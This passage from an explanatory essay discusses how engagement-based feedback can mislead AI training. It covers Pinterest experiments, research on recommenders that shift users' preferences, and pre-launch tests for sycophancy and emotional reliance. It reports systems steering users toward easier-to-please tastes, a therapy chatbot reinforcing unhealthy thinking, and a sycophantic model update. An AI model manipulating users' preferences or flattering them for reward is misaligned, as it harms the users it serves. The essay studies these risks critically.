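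The method also failed when impulse and value faded at the same speed, because it could no longer separate them. Dependence would cause a similar problem, since it can bring someone back for months without a matching benefit, and the model would count those visits as lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, has used a related approach on real users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring long chains of related ones predicted this change, but skimming many subjects did not predict it after the researchers accounted for how much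 people had seen. The company then rewarded its recommender system for prompting these deeper kinds of activity. In one experiment, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

In another experiment, Pinterest penalised images that people opened and closed again within a second. Results improved overall, but "non-core" users, a group defined by their pattern of use, became less engaged and less likely to return. Core users who closed an image within a second usually took no further action, but for non-core users the threshold was nearer half a second. When Pinterest set a separate limit for each group, the trends were positive for both. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that leaving after one reply means the same thing for a first-time user as for someone with a year's experience.

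Pinterest measured success by activity, time spent and return visits, none of which shows whether people were glad they came back. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users, between conversations, whether their recent use had been worthwhile. Suppose a new version raises visits from 100 to 105, but the share that people call worthwhile falls from 80% to 76%. Counting visits alone would make this look like an improvement, even though the number of worthwhile visits stays at about 80 and the number of others rises from 20 to 25.

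### When training changes what people want

Using an assistant can shape people's preferences, even the ones they have considered carefully. Suppose that 60 of 100 new users prefer plainer replies, and that after three months with a warm assistant, 70 of the same 100 prefer warmer ones. Everyone votes once in each round, so caps and propensity weights have nothing to correct. The later result accurately describes what these users want now, but the company can't use it to determine whether it should have changed their preferences.

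Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a way to discourage such changes. In their simulation, some tastes made users' choices more predictable and so easier to satisfy. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed people towards those tastes. The researchers then trained another version that also had to score well by the preferences people had at the start and by those they would have developed if the system had shown them random items.

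| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Engagement only | With the two added standards |
|---|---|---|
| Users' current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The added standards lowered engagement, as users judged it at the time, by about 30%, but made the recommendations far better by the other two standards. A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the two approaches correctly but overestimated the engagement-only system's total across the three standards, at about 8.9 when the true figure was about 6.3.

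The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded. They noted that nobody had yet measured how often this happens in practice. An assistant also has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations. The nearest might be people still waiting for access, or people using a deliberately plain version of the assistant.

Choosing a baseline means choosing whose preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this in its main example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one +100. After three recommendations the total is +100, so a system that adds up his ratings as they arrive will convert him. The same three recommendations score −300 by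 his original preferences.

The paper compares eight ways of deciding which judgments count and finds a serious flaw in each. Five of them have rough equivalents in user feedback:

| Whose judgment counts | Rough equivalent in feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | First-session ratings | Locks in early views, even harmful ones |
| The user at each moment | Ratings from every session | Rewards making people easier to please |
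| The user at the end | Ratings from long-standing users | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The user as they would have been without the AI | Ratings from a comparison group | Rules out improvements the AI could have helped with |
| Every version of the user | Changes that all of these groups prefer | May leave the AI unable to do anything |

Favoring first-time users' ratings is therefore not neutral. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns a client's preferences at the start, when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking after he might have begun to question it. Relying on long-standing users has the opposite problem, because any change that people come to accept then counts as good.

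A longer horizon doesn't reliably solve this. It can reveal delayed harms, such as the trust a site loses through misleading headlines, but it also gives a system time to gain reward by changing people. Delayed feedback therefore helps more with bad purchases than with altered tastes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct rule exists, though they point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

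A company could keep each person's first-session judgments and compare them with later ones. If they conflict over a change to the assistant, someone has to decide whether users have learned something or the assistant has merely changed their tastes. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that both early and late judgments are needed, because relationship-seeking AI became less engaging with use but left people more interested in AI companionship.

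### Is it paternalistic to limit heavy users' influence?

Heavy users could object that they know the product best and that a company shouldn't treat their enthusiasm as a sign of a problem. Giving their feedback less weight would discard informed judgment and might make the assistant worse for everyone.

This objection is weak against equal weight per person, because heavy users still have as much influence as anyone else. Counting every comparison equally isn't neutral either, since it gives more influence to people with more time. The point about expertise is stronger, but it applies mainly to tasks where people find out whether an answer worked. A company could give experienced users more weight on programming questions, especially if their past choices had predicted which code would run, without giving them more influence over how affectionate the assistant is.

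The objection applies most strongly to giving less weight to feedback from users the company labels as dependent. Such labels would often be wrong, since heavy use can have innocent causes, and the company would have to make sensitive guesses about its users' mental state. Limits that apply to everyone avoid both problems.

To avoid imposing anyone's idea of a good life, Anderson and colleagues would keep the ordinary assistant and add an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether this mode only carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. It would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it or switch it off. The researchers concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because the default setting and the wording of the options still influence what people choose. The mode may also miss those who need it most,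 since someone who uses an assistant for constant reassurance has little reason to choose a mode that offers less of it.

### Tests before launch

Companies have said more about testing finished models than about correcting the feedback that trains them. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. In October 2025 it said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

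Launch tests can catch a harmful result even when outsiders and developers don't know which signal produced it. But they detect only the behaviour they test for, as the missing sycophancy test showed in April 2025, and a model can encourage dependence slightly more with each release and still pass. Anderson and colleagues recommend running the same tests after every major update and checking whether the results have shifted. They also argue that features added on top of a model won't be enough if its training still rewards immediate approval. A break reminder, for example, interrupts a long conversation but leaves the reward model unchanged.
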